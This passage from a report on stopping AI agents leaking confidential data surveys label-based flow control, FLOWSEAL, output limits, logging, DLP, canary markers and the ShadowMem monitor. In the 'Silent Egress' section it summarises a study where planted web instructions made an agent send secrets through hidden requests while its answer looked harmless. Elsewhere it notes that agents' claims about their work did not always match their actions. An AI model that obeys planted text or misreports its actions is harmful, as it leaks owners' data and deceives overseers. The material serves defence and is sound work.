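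These results are about injection, so they are weaker evidence about leaks with no attacker. FIDES can enforce two rules for outgoing data. One requires that no untrusted text influenced the decision to send the data, and the other requires that every recipient has permission to read it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) builds on FIDES and lets a message go out if it meets either rule. An agent that had read only trusted internal files could then send a confidential report to the wrong colleague, because the system would treat the choice of recipient as the user's own. An organisation worried about misjudgements like those in Cyberhaven's test would have to enforce the recipient rule every time and accept more blocked messages.

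FIDES also tracks only the direct movement of data. Someone who sees an agent's actions may still infer sensitive information from them, for example if the agent books a room for merger lawyers just after reading a secret memo. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee that covers such clues, but it would forbid almost any visible action after the agent reads a secret.

A person can approve exceptions to the label rules. Kolluri and colleagues point out that many unprotected agents already ask for approval before any consequential action, so comparing completion rates alone is unfair to label checks. Labels let the system ask only when an action might break a rule. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, is given the rules and takes them into account when planning. Compared with FIDES, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals on AgentDojo and completed up to 9% more tasks without any approvals.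 The approval count assumes that people would approve every blocked step in a task that succeeded. The researchers had users approve each message rather than lower the secrecy label of a whole piece of data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. One model writes the whole plan as a short program, using only the user's request, and a quarantined model extracts facts from documents. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), an interpreter runs the plan and records where each value came from and who may read it. A policy written in ordinary code allows or denies each tool call. FIDES lets the planning model open a variable if it accepts the tighter label, but a CaMeL plan can't change in response to what the documents contain.

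*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all the injections in AgentDojo while keeping task performance comparable. But task performance depends heavily on the model. CaMeL completed 74.3% of the travel tasks with o4-mini but only 1.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SoK* (2026) adds that CaMeL relies on a trustworthy request and correct policies, and that several flows can still combine into a leak when the policy permits each of them. The Lowmere documents are an example of such a combination.

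### Tracking capabilities in code

CaMeL checks values while a plan runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that checks the agent's code before it runs. The agent writes short Scala programs instead of calling tools directly. A capability here, like Hardy's, is an object that grants access to something, such as a file or a network address. The compiler works out which capabilities each piece of code can use and rejects code that breaks the rules.

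Secret data arrives in a sealed wrapper. The agent may run a calculation on the contents only if the compiler can confirm that the calculation has no access to files, the network or any other route by which data could leave. The result is also sealed. If the agent needs to summarise a secret document, a separate trusted model does it and returns a sealed summary. The user can read the summary on screen, but the agent's model sees only a row of asterisks. The design protects secrets from the agent's model and assumes that the user is allowed to see them.

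The researchers gave agents a software project with a folder of secrets and ran 131 trials for each of two models. Most trials combined an ordinary task with a planted instruction. In the other 11, the user asked for secrets directly or under false pretences. With the wrapper, no secret appeared in either model's output. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 1.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 8.4%. Eight of MiniMax's leaks came in the 11 trials with a malicious user. The wrapper didn't make the agents less useful. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with it and 83.3% without it.

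Odersky and colleagues also ran TACIT on AgentDojo and compared it with CaMeL's published results. The completion rates below are again simple averages over the four kinds of task.

| Model | CaMeL: tasks completed | TACIT: tasks completed | Successful attacks on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 53% | 0 of 963 |
| o4-mini | 72% | 57% | 1 of 963 |

Neither system is clearly more useful. Having to write Scala did little to lower scores on two general benchmarks. On customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls, and on software repairs one model scored 1.6 points lower. TACIT does not cover information that leaks through timing, and its guarantee no longer holds once the agent starts an outside program.

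### FLOWSEAL

Many defences rely on the agent's own model to recognise a request for private data. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a structural weakness, because the requester writes much of the text the model bases its decision on. They tested personal assistants that held sensitive records about someone, using three kinds of request that looked like ordinary collaboration and contained no prompt injection.

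They compared their own system, FLOWSEAL, with five defences that relied on a model's judgement. Three of the five came from an automated search that had repeatedly improved attacks and defences against each other. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.2 and went through each of 105 simulated scenarios three times. The table gives the range of leakage across the three kinds of request. The benign tasks needed no sensitive information. For the last column, the person concerned was willing to consent, so sharing the records was the right result.

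| Defence | Sensitive items leaked | Benign tasks completed | Authorised items shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about consent | 13.3–54.7% | 75.9% | 63.2% |
| Two-step consent procedure | 43.8–75.6% | 44.7% | 66.6% |
| Stricter two-step procedure | 39.7–69.7% | 60.7% | 61.0% |
| Instruction to consider privacy | 43.8–89.9% | 56.8% | Not tested |
| Model that filters outgoing text | 54.2–63.9% | 25.1% | 85.6% |
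| FLOWSEAL | 0.5–2.3% | 72.4% | 32.7% |

The two-step procedure had leaked only 1.9% to 3.0% of items under the attacks from the automated search. It required the agent to check identity and consent whenever someone requested information, but the agent often didn't recognize the new requests as such, so it didn't start the procedure. Across all eight attacks in the study, including older ones, FLOWSEAL leaked between 0% and 3.3%.

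FLOWSEAL puts the decision to run a check outside the agent's model. Before the agent starts work, someone registers the sensitive records, with their owners and permitted recipients, or software does this from existing permissions. A program then intercepts every attempt to write or share something:

1. If the recipient is on the owner's trusted list, the program lets the text through.
2. If the recipient is on the blocked list, the program stops it.
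3. For anyone else, the program looks for protected records that may have influenced the text and that the recipient may not see.
4. If there are any, a separate model compares them with the text and answers "safe" or "blocked".

The agent can also ask the owner for consent. The separate model receives only the records and the proposed text, so it isn't exposed to a persuasive story in the conversation.

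Shim and colleagues prove that protected data can't reach an unauthorised recipient unless this separate model makes a mistake. When they replaced the model with a rule that blocked every doubtful message, label creep reached its extreme and the agent completed none of the benign tasks, partly because the simulated owners ignored requests for consent. When they let every doubtful message through, the agent leaked 24.9% of items on one of the three kinds of request, compared with 0.5% for the full system. The system therefore needs a language model to decide which doubtful messages to allow.

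That model sometimes misses a secret that the agent has reworded, and sometimes blocks a harmless message that only mentions a record's name. It also can't protect a record that nobody registered, and one health detail leaked this way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues more generally that a model used as a checker has no precise specification, so nobody can prove that it will apply the intended policy.

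Completion of benign tasks fell only from 75.9% to 72.4% with FLOWSEAL, but none of those tasks required it to release anything sensitive. When the owner would have agreed to share, FLOWSEAL released only 32.7% of the items, about half as many as the next lowest defence, and its agents asked for consent less often. In an office where staff exchange confidential material all day, this could be a more serious problem than the few lost benign tasks.

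The study excludes prompt injection, compromised tools, altered tool descriptions, break-ins to the agent's infrastructure and side channels such as traffic analysis. It also assumes the agent would not leak data on purpose, which rules out backdoored models. Shim and colleagues accept that an injection could get information out without triggering FLOWSEAL's checks, and rely on other defences to prevent that. They didn't test FIDES. They write that its enforcement depends on the agent's model, but in Costa and colleagues' published design, a separate program checks the labels.

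FLOWSEAL also worked in a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts. On one kind of request, an agent whose checker could only give advice leaked 34.7% of items, while an agent with FLOWSEAL leaked none. In the simulations, FLOWSEAL added about two cents to the cost of a run and 37% to the response time.

Comparing meanings might also help with secrets that an agent infers. If someone registered the board memo about Lowmere, the separate model could compare it with the agent's advice to the purchasing manager and block the sentence about the purchase, even though the agent had inferred the purchase from three other documents. The system would have to check what the agent tells the manager, and the study did not test such a case.

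### Limiting what an answer can carry

An organisation can also restrict the form of the output, so that even a wrong decision reveals little. If an answer can take only N different values, it carries at most

log₂ N bits.

One bit is enough to distinguish two equally likely possibilities. Suppose the project X agent reports on a form with five fields (schedule, budget, staffing, testing and suppliers), each with eight fixed options. There are 8⁵ = 32,768 ways to fill it in, so a completed form can carry at most log₂ 32,768 = 15 bits. The free-text figures in the table are based on a model that chooses each token from 100,000 possible tokens.

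| Output | Possible values | Limit for one answer | Limit for ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit | 10 bits |
| Five fields, eight options each | 32,768 | 15 bits | 150 bits |
| Free text of 200 tokens | 100,000²⁰⁰ | About 3,300 bits | About 33,000 bits |

Ordinary prose carries far less information than its length allows, because most sequences of tokens make no sense. But 200 tokens are enough to convey an engineer's diagnosis or the terms of a contract, and text with no maximum length can carry any amount of information. The form can't hold such details. Someone can also review all 40 options before the agent first uses the form, which nobody can do for every possible paragraph.

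FIDES can build these limits into its labels. It can require the quarantined model to answer yes or no, or to choose from a fixed list, and a policy can then accept the answer where it would reject free text from the same source. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their benchmark test because most of the tasks didn't need it, so their results don't show how much it reduces usefulness.

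The limit protects long secrets better than short ones. If someone's best chance of guessing a secret is p, an answer with N possible values can raise that chance to at most N × p. For a random ten-digit account number, one yes/no answer raises the chance from 1 in 10 billion to at most 1 in 5 billion, and one completed form raises it to at most about 1 in 305,000. The limit does not protect a one-bit secret such as the Lowmere purchase, so the organisation still has to decide which questions an agent may answer, even when the answers are short.

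The count of possible values must include every outcome the recipient can observe. If the agent can also refuse to answer, a yes/no question has three outcomes and can carry log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6 bits. The time the agent takes to answer may reveal more.

An agent can leak more data with each answer. If it gives k answers with N possible values each, there are Nᵏ possible sequences, so it can leak at most k × log₂ N bits. Twenty yes/no answers can single out one record among more than a million, and nine forms can carry a 128-bit encryption key. A limit on each answer is therefore only useful if the system also counts the answers, including those it gives to different people, who may compare them.

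## Monitoring what the agent sends out

Permission rules and label checks can fail without anyone noticing at first, as Copilot's did. An organisation therefore also needs to monitor its agents, by recording what they read and send and checking those records for leaks. If it checks before delivery, it can stop a leak rather than only find out later who received what.

### What to record

| Place | What the record shows | Does it exist on an isolated network? |
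|---|---|---|
| Documents read | Which files entered the context, for which user and request | Yes |
| Tool calls | What the agent did, including the exact text it passed to each tool | Yes |
| Messages | What each person or other agent received | Yes |
| Saved files | Where the text went and who can open that folder | Yes |
| Printing | Which account printed which file, but not who picked up the paper | Yes |
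| Removable media | Which files someone copied to which drive | Yes, unless the site has disabled the ports |
| Transfers between networks | Which file crossed and who approved it | Yes, if the site allows transfers |
| Outbound requests | The address and the data sent to it | Only requests to internal servers |

These records are much more useful when linked. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends logging the user, the request and each retrieved document together, so that someone can check whether the user had a right to every document. It also recommends comparing the agent's raw answer with the version the user received. If a scanner flagged sensitive content but the two versions are almost identical, the filter probably failed. Recording which rule allowed or removed each item helps identify software updates that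 have switched off a working filter.

The logs can also leak sensitive data. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that an agent's database query reveals which records it was looking for. A technician who sees a search for Lowmere's pension debts learns that someone is looking into them, even if the search found nothing. Zhang and colleagues describe a travel-booking agent that books a flight correctly, while the monitoring software stores the customer's card number and security code in plain text. They recommend masking such fields before storage and recording who opens the logs.

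### Why checking the answer is not enough

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how much a monitor misses if it inspects only the agent's answer. They asked an agent to summarise web pages containing planted instructions and recorded its network traffic. In 423 of 480 runs, the agent sent a request to a server that stood in for the attacker's. In 95% of the successful attacks, the sensitive data left only through such requests, and the answer shown to the user looked harmless.

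The agent never contacted that server in 120 further runs with ordinary pages, which confirms that the planted text caused the requests. A company monitoring traffic could still get false alarms, because it has to judge addresses it has never seen before, whereas the researchers knew that any request to their server was a bad sign.

The high success rate probably doesn't apply to current products. The agent ran on a small, seven-billion-parameter model, had almost no safety instructions, and had the secrets placed directly in its context. The finding about where to look depends less on the model, because any agent can do one thing through a tool and describe another in its answer. On an isolated network, the tool call might save a file or send internal mail instead of contacting an outside server.

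Lan and colleagues also compared defences, with 30 runs for each. Two-thirds of the attacks still succeeded when the model was told to ignore instructions in web pages. A list of permitted addresses, enforced outside the model, stopped all of them. A keyword filter triggered in only 23.3% of runs, but the paper reports that no data leaked in the other runs either. That result is harder to interpret, because every run without a defence leaked.

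Tool calls also matter in ordinary work, when there is no attacker. Baek and colleagues tested agents on tasks of this kind. In one, the agent had to arrange a meeting with another company and email everyone a summary of the last meeting. The notes included a private reminder to consider suing that company. A language model scored the result by reading the text and attachments that the agent had passed to the mail tool. Across all the tasks, between 15% and 58% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model and the test environment.

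The researchers also found that agents' claims didn't always match their actions, so an agent's own account of its work can't replace the log. When an agent never sent an email, the researchers scored that email's safety as "not applicable" instead of safe. A company likewise shouldn't count unsent messages as safe in its own figures, since an agent that fails at most of its tasks may leak very little.

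### How data loss prevention works

DLP software looks for sensitive content in three main ways.

**Patterns** describe the form of the data. For example, a payment card number has a certain length and ends in a check digit calculated from the other digits. Patterns are fast to check and work well for card or tax numbers. However, about one random number in ten passes the check-digit test, so the software usually also looks for nearby words such as "card".

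**Fingerprints** detect copies of known documents. Monitoring software divides a confidential document into overlapping runs of words and stores a short code calculated from each run. A 500-word memo, for example, has 493 runs of eight words. If an agent copies a 30-word sentence from the memo unchanged, the output contains 23 of those runs and the software finds the match.

**Classifiers** are models trained to recognise kinds of text, such as contracts or medical notes. They don't need an exact match, but they make more mistakes than exact matching does. Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) note in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* that such systems can miss sensitive text written in specialist language, while broad rules cause costly false alarms.

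A summary can convey a document's meaning without repeating its wording. Suppose the staffing note in the Lowmere example reads "140 people will join the valve division on 1 March, keeping their existing contracts". An agent might summarise this as "The supplier's staff transfer to us in early spring". The summary contains no number for a pattern to match and shares no run of eight words with the note. A classifier might recognise it as a sentence about staffing, but the company sends many of those. The agent rewords the note as part of summarising it, not to hide anything.

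DLP is still worth having, because fingerprints should catch most copies of entire files, like those that agents published in Cyberhaven's test. Finding reworked facts requires comparing meanings, which is why Baek and colleagues used a language model rather than fixed patterns. Qiao and colleagues used a language model that agreed with human reviewers about 90% of the time. That is accurate enough for comparing models in an experiment, but it could still produce many false alarms in an office.

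### Hidden markers in documents

A monitor can look for a marker that someone placed in a text beforehand, without judging what the text means. Raz and colleagues calculate an identifier from a secret key and put it into the text of selected documents, where human readers don't notice it. A filter in front of a language model checks all incoming text for these identifiers and can block a request before the model reads it.

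The filter therefore checks what goes into an AI service, not what an agent sends out. Its main purpose is to detect stolen or carelessly uploaded documents. The organisation can mark existing files or create decoys, which are realistic documents that nobody needs for their work.

In 800 trials on 100 unmarked documents, the detectors produced no false matches. Marking an existing file and checking a request for that kind of marker each took less than a millisecond. Decoys had an additional kind of marker that took 1.4 to 4 seconds to create and about 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to check. At least 99% of the markers survived ordinary copying and reformatting. In a simulated attack, malicious software used a language model to examine 288 files, two of which had markers. The filter stopped the software at the first request containing a marked file, before it had encrypted anything.

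None of the markers survived when a language model rewrote the text, so they are a poor way to check an agent's summaries, even when nobody is trying to remove the markers. The system also needs the AI provider's cooperation or a filter that the organisation runs itself. Raz and colleagues exclude attackers who use their own local model, because the text would never pass through the filter.

An isolated site that runs its own model could put the filter in front of that model. Decoy files would be more useful there than markers in ordinary files, which would trigger an alert whenever an agent read them for a legitimate reason. An agent renewing a valve contract has no need to open a decoy salary list, so an alert could show that its access is too broad or that something has misled it. The researchers didn't test this use. Even without false matches, the filter could raise false alarms, because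 a broad search could bring a decoy into the context by accident.

### Watching a whole task

Some leaks are hard to recognise from any single action. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a strategy document, look up a contact, and then email the document to that contact. Each step is routine office work, but by the end the agent has sent a confidential plan to a possible competitor.

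The researchers' system, ShadowMem, uses a small separate model to keep notes on anything relevant to security. Before each action, it does two things:

- It updates the notes: mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁).
- It approves or rejects the action: dₜ = J(aₜ | mₜ).

Here m is the notes, s is the latest completed step, a is the agent's proposed action and d is the decision. M and J are the same model, used as note-taker and judge. In the example, the note-taker first records that the document is confidential and then that the contact works elsewhere. The judge allows the two searches and stops the email.

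Rereading the full history before every action would also work, but the total reading would grow with the square of the number of steps. Checking only the latest step would take little compute but would miss connections between steps. The researchers rewarded notes that led to correct decisions at later steps, which trained the model to keep the details it would need.

In a test where the user was the attacker, ShadowMem cut the attack success rate from 100% to 8.3%, and the agent still completed 94.4% of ordinary tasks. ShadowMem processed about 7,000 extra tokens per task, compared with 12,900 for a trained judge that read the raw record. Without training, ShadowMem stopped every attack but also every ordinary task. The attack success rate rose to 25% when a strong automated attacker could read ShadowMem's notes, so an organisation should keep such notes away from users.

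The test used only the 18 or so ordinary tasks left over after training, so 94.4% means that ShadowMem stopped one of them by mistake. With so few tasks, the true false-alarm rate could be well under 1% or as high as 27%. At the measured rate, ShadowMem would mistakenly stop about 56 tasks a day in an office that runs 1,000.

In a larger test, which planted instructions in the material that agents read, ShadowMem reduced average attack success from between 49% and 59% to below 1% for three agent models, while task completion fell by less than three percentage points. Both tests involved attacks, and ShadowMem learned from examples of attacks, so it is unclear how well it would catch an agent that simply includes too much in a report. ShadowMem suits isolated networks because its model, at four billion parameters, is small enough to run on local hardware.

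### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when leaks are rare. Suppose an organisation's agents produce 20,000 outputs a day, four of which are leaks. The monitor detects 90% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs. On an average day, it catches 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 leaks and raises 19,996 × 0.01 ≈ 200 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alerts are real leaks.

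In general, if p is the share of outputs that are leaks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

In this example p is only 0.0002, so f matters far more than d. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless output in 5,500. Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about software that looks for break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the factor that limits its performance.

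An organisation may find it easier to reduce the number of outputs that need checking. Suppose it restricts what its agents can read, so that three-quarters of the outputs come from agents that can't open anything sensitive, and two of the four leaks are prevented. Or suppose 90% of outputs go only to people who may read every source, so the monitor skips those outputs. The table shows the effect of each change, with the false-alarm rate still at 1%.

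| Change | Outputs checked | Leaks among them | False alarms | Leaks caught | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 4 | 200 | 3.6 | 1.8% |
| Monitor detects every leak | 20,000 | 4 | 200 | 4 | 2.0% |
| Narrower reading rights | 5,000 | 2 | 50 | 1.8 | 3.5% |
| Restricted recipients | 2,000 | 4 | 20 | 3.6 | 15% |
| Both restrictions | 500 | 2 | 5 | 1.8 | 27% |

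Detecting every leak barely raises the share of alerts that are real. Narrowing what the agent can read doesn't raise it much either, but it cuts false alarms by three-quarters and prevents two leaks, which is better than catching them. Restricting recipients raises the share most because it removes harmless outputs from the check but not the leaks.

That last result assumes that none of the outputs the monitor skips contain leaks. The monitor would have skipped the Lowmere leak, since the purchasing manager was allowed to read all three documents. A company with secrets of that kind would still have to check some outputs whose recipients have all the necessary permissions.

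### Blocking, delaying or recording

When a monitor raises an alert, the organisation can block the output, hold it for a person to review, or deliver it and keep a record.

Blocking is the only one of these that prevents a leak without waiting for anyone. It works best with exact rules, such as a ban on requests to unlisted addresses or on copying labelled files to a drive. If the detector raises false alerts, blocking also stops legitimate work. In the original example, blocking every alert stops about 55 harmless outputs for each leak it prevents. This makes sense only if a leak does at least 55 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked output, which may be true of a merger plan but probably not of an internal phone list. With both restrictions in place, blocking stops about three harmless outputs for each leak it prevents.

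Delaying an output gives someone time to correct the monitor's mistakes. This works well for files leaving an isolated network, because a person often has to approve them anyway and a few hours may not matter. It is impractical for chat, where users expect an answer in seconds. Reviewing the roughly 204 daily alerts in the original example would take 17 hours at five minutes each, which is more than two people can do in a working day. *Intrusion Detection*, a set of University of Texas lecture slides, warns that frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore or disable the system.

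Recording doesn't interrupt anyone, so an organisation can do it for every output. If a salary list leaks, the organisation can use the record to find out which colleagues read it, fix the permissions that let it out and ask those colleagues to delete it. But recording can't undo the leak, and if nobody reads the log, it won't help anyone discover the leak either. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the underlying dilemma that acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that set how long to wait before responding.

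A sensible arrangement would block outputs that break an exact rule, hold uncertain ones that are about to leave the network or reach a large group, and record the rest. Some other internal messages would need holding too, because a message sent to the wrong colleague can still do serious harm.

Human review is a limited safeguard. Lan and colleagues argue that asking users to approve every network request takes away much of the benefit of an agent, and that users usually can't tell whether a request is legitimate. A dedicated reviewer has more time but faces a similar problem. If the agent writes "testing moves to Monday while we arrange cover" in an update, the reviewer can't tell whether it got this from a public schedule or from an email about the lead engineer's illness.

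The reviewer needs to see the recipients, the documents the agent opened, and which of those documents each recipient isn't allowed to read. Even then the reviewer can't be certain, because a list of opened documents doesn't show which ones influenced a particular sentence. Reviewers can also get into the habit of approving everything without reading it, since that is the right decision more than 98% of the time when fewer than 2% of alerts are real. The organisation could add a few invented leaks to the queue to check that reviewers are paying attention.

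Showing reviewers the sources also gives them access to the secrets. Only 12 people are allowed to know about the Lowmere deal, so if the monitor sends the agent's advice to a security analyst who isn't one of them, the review leaks the deal. One of the 12 could review the advice instead, but the company would have to send those alerts to that person without telling its security staff why.
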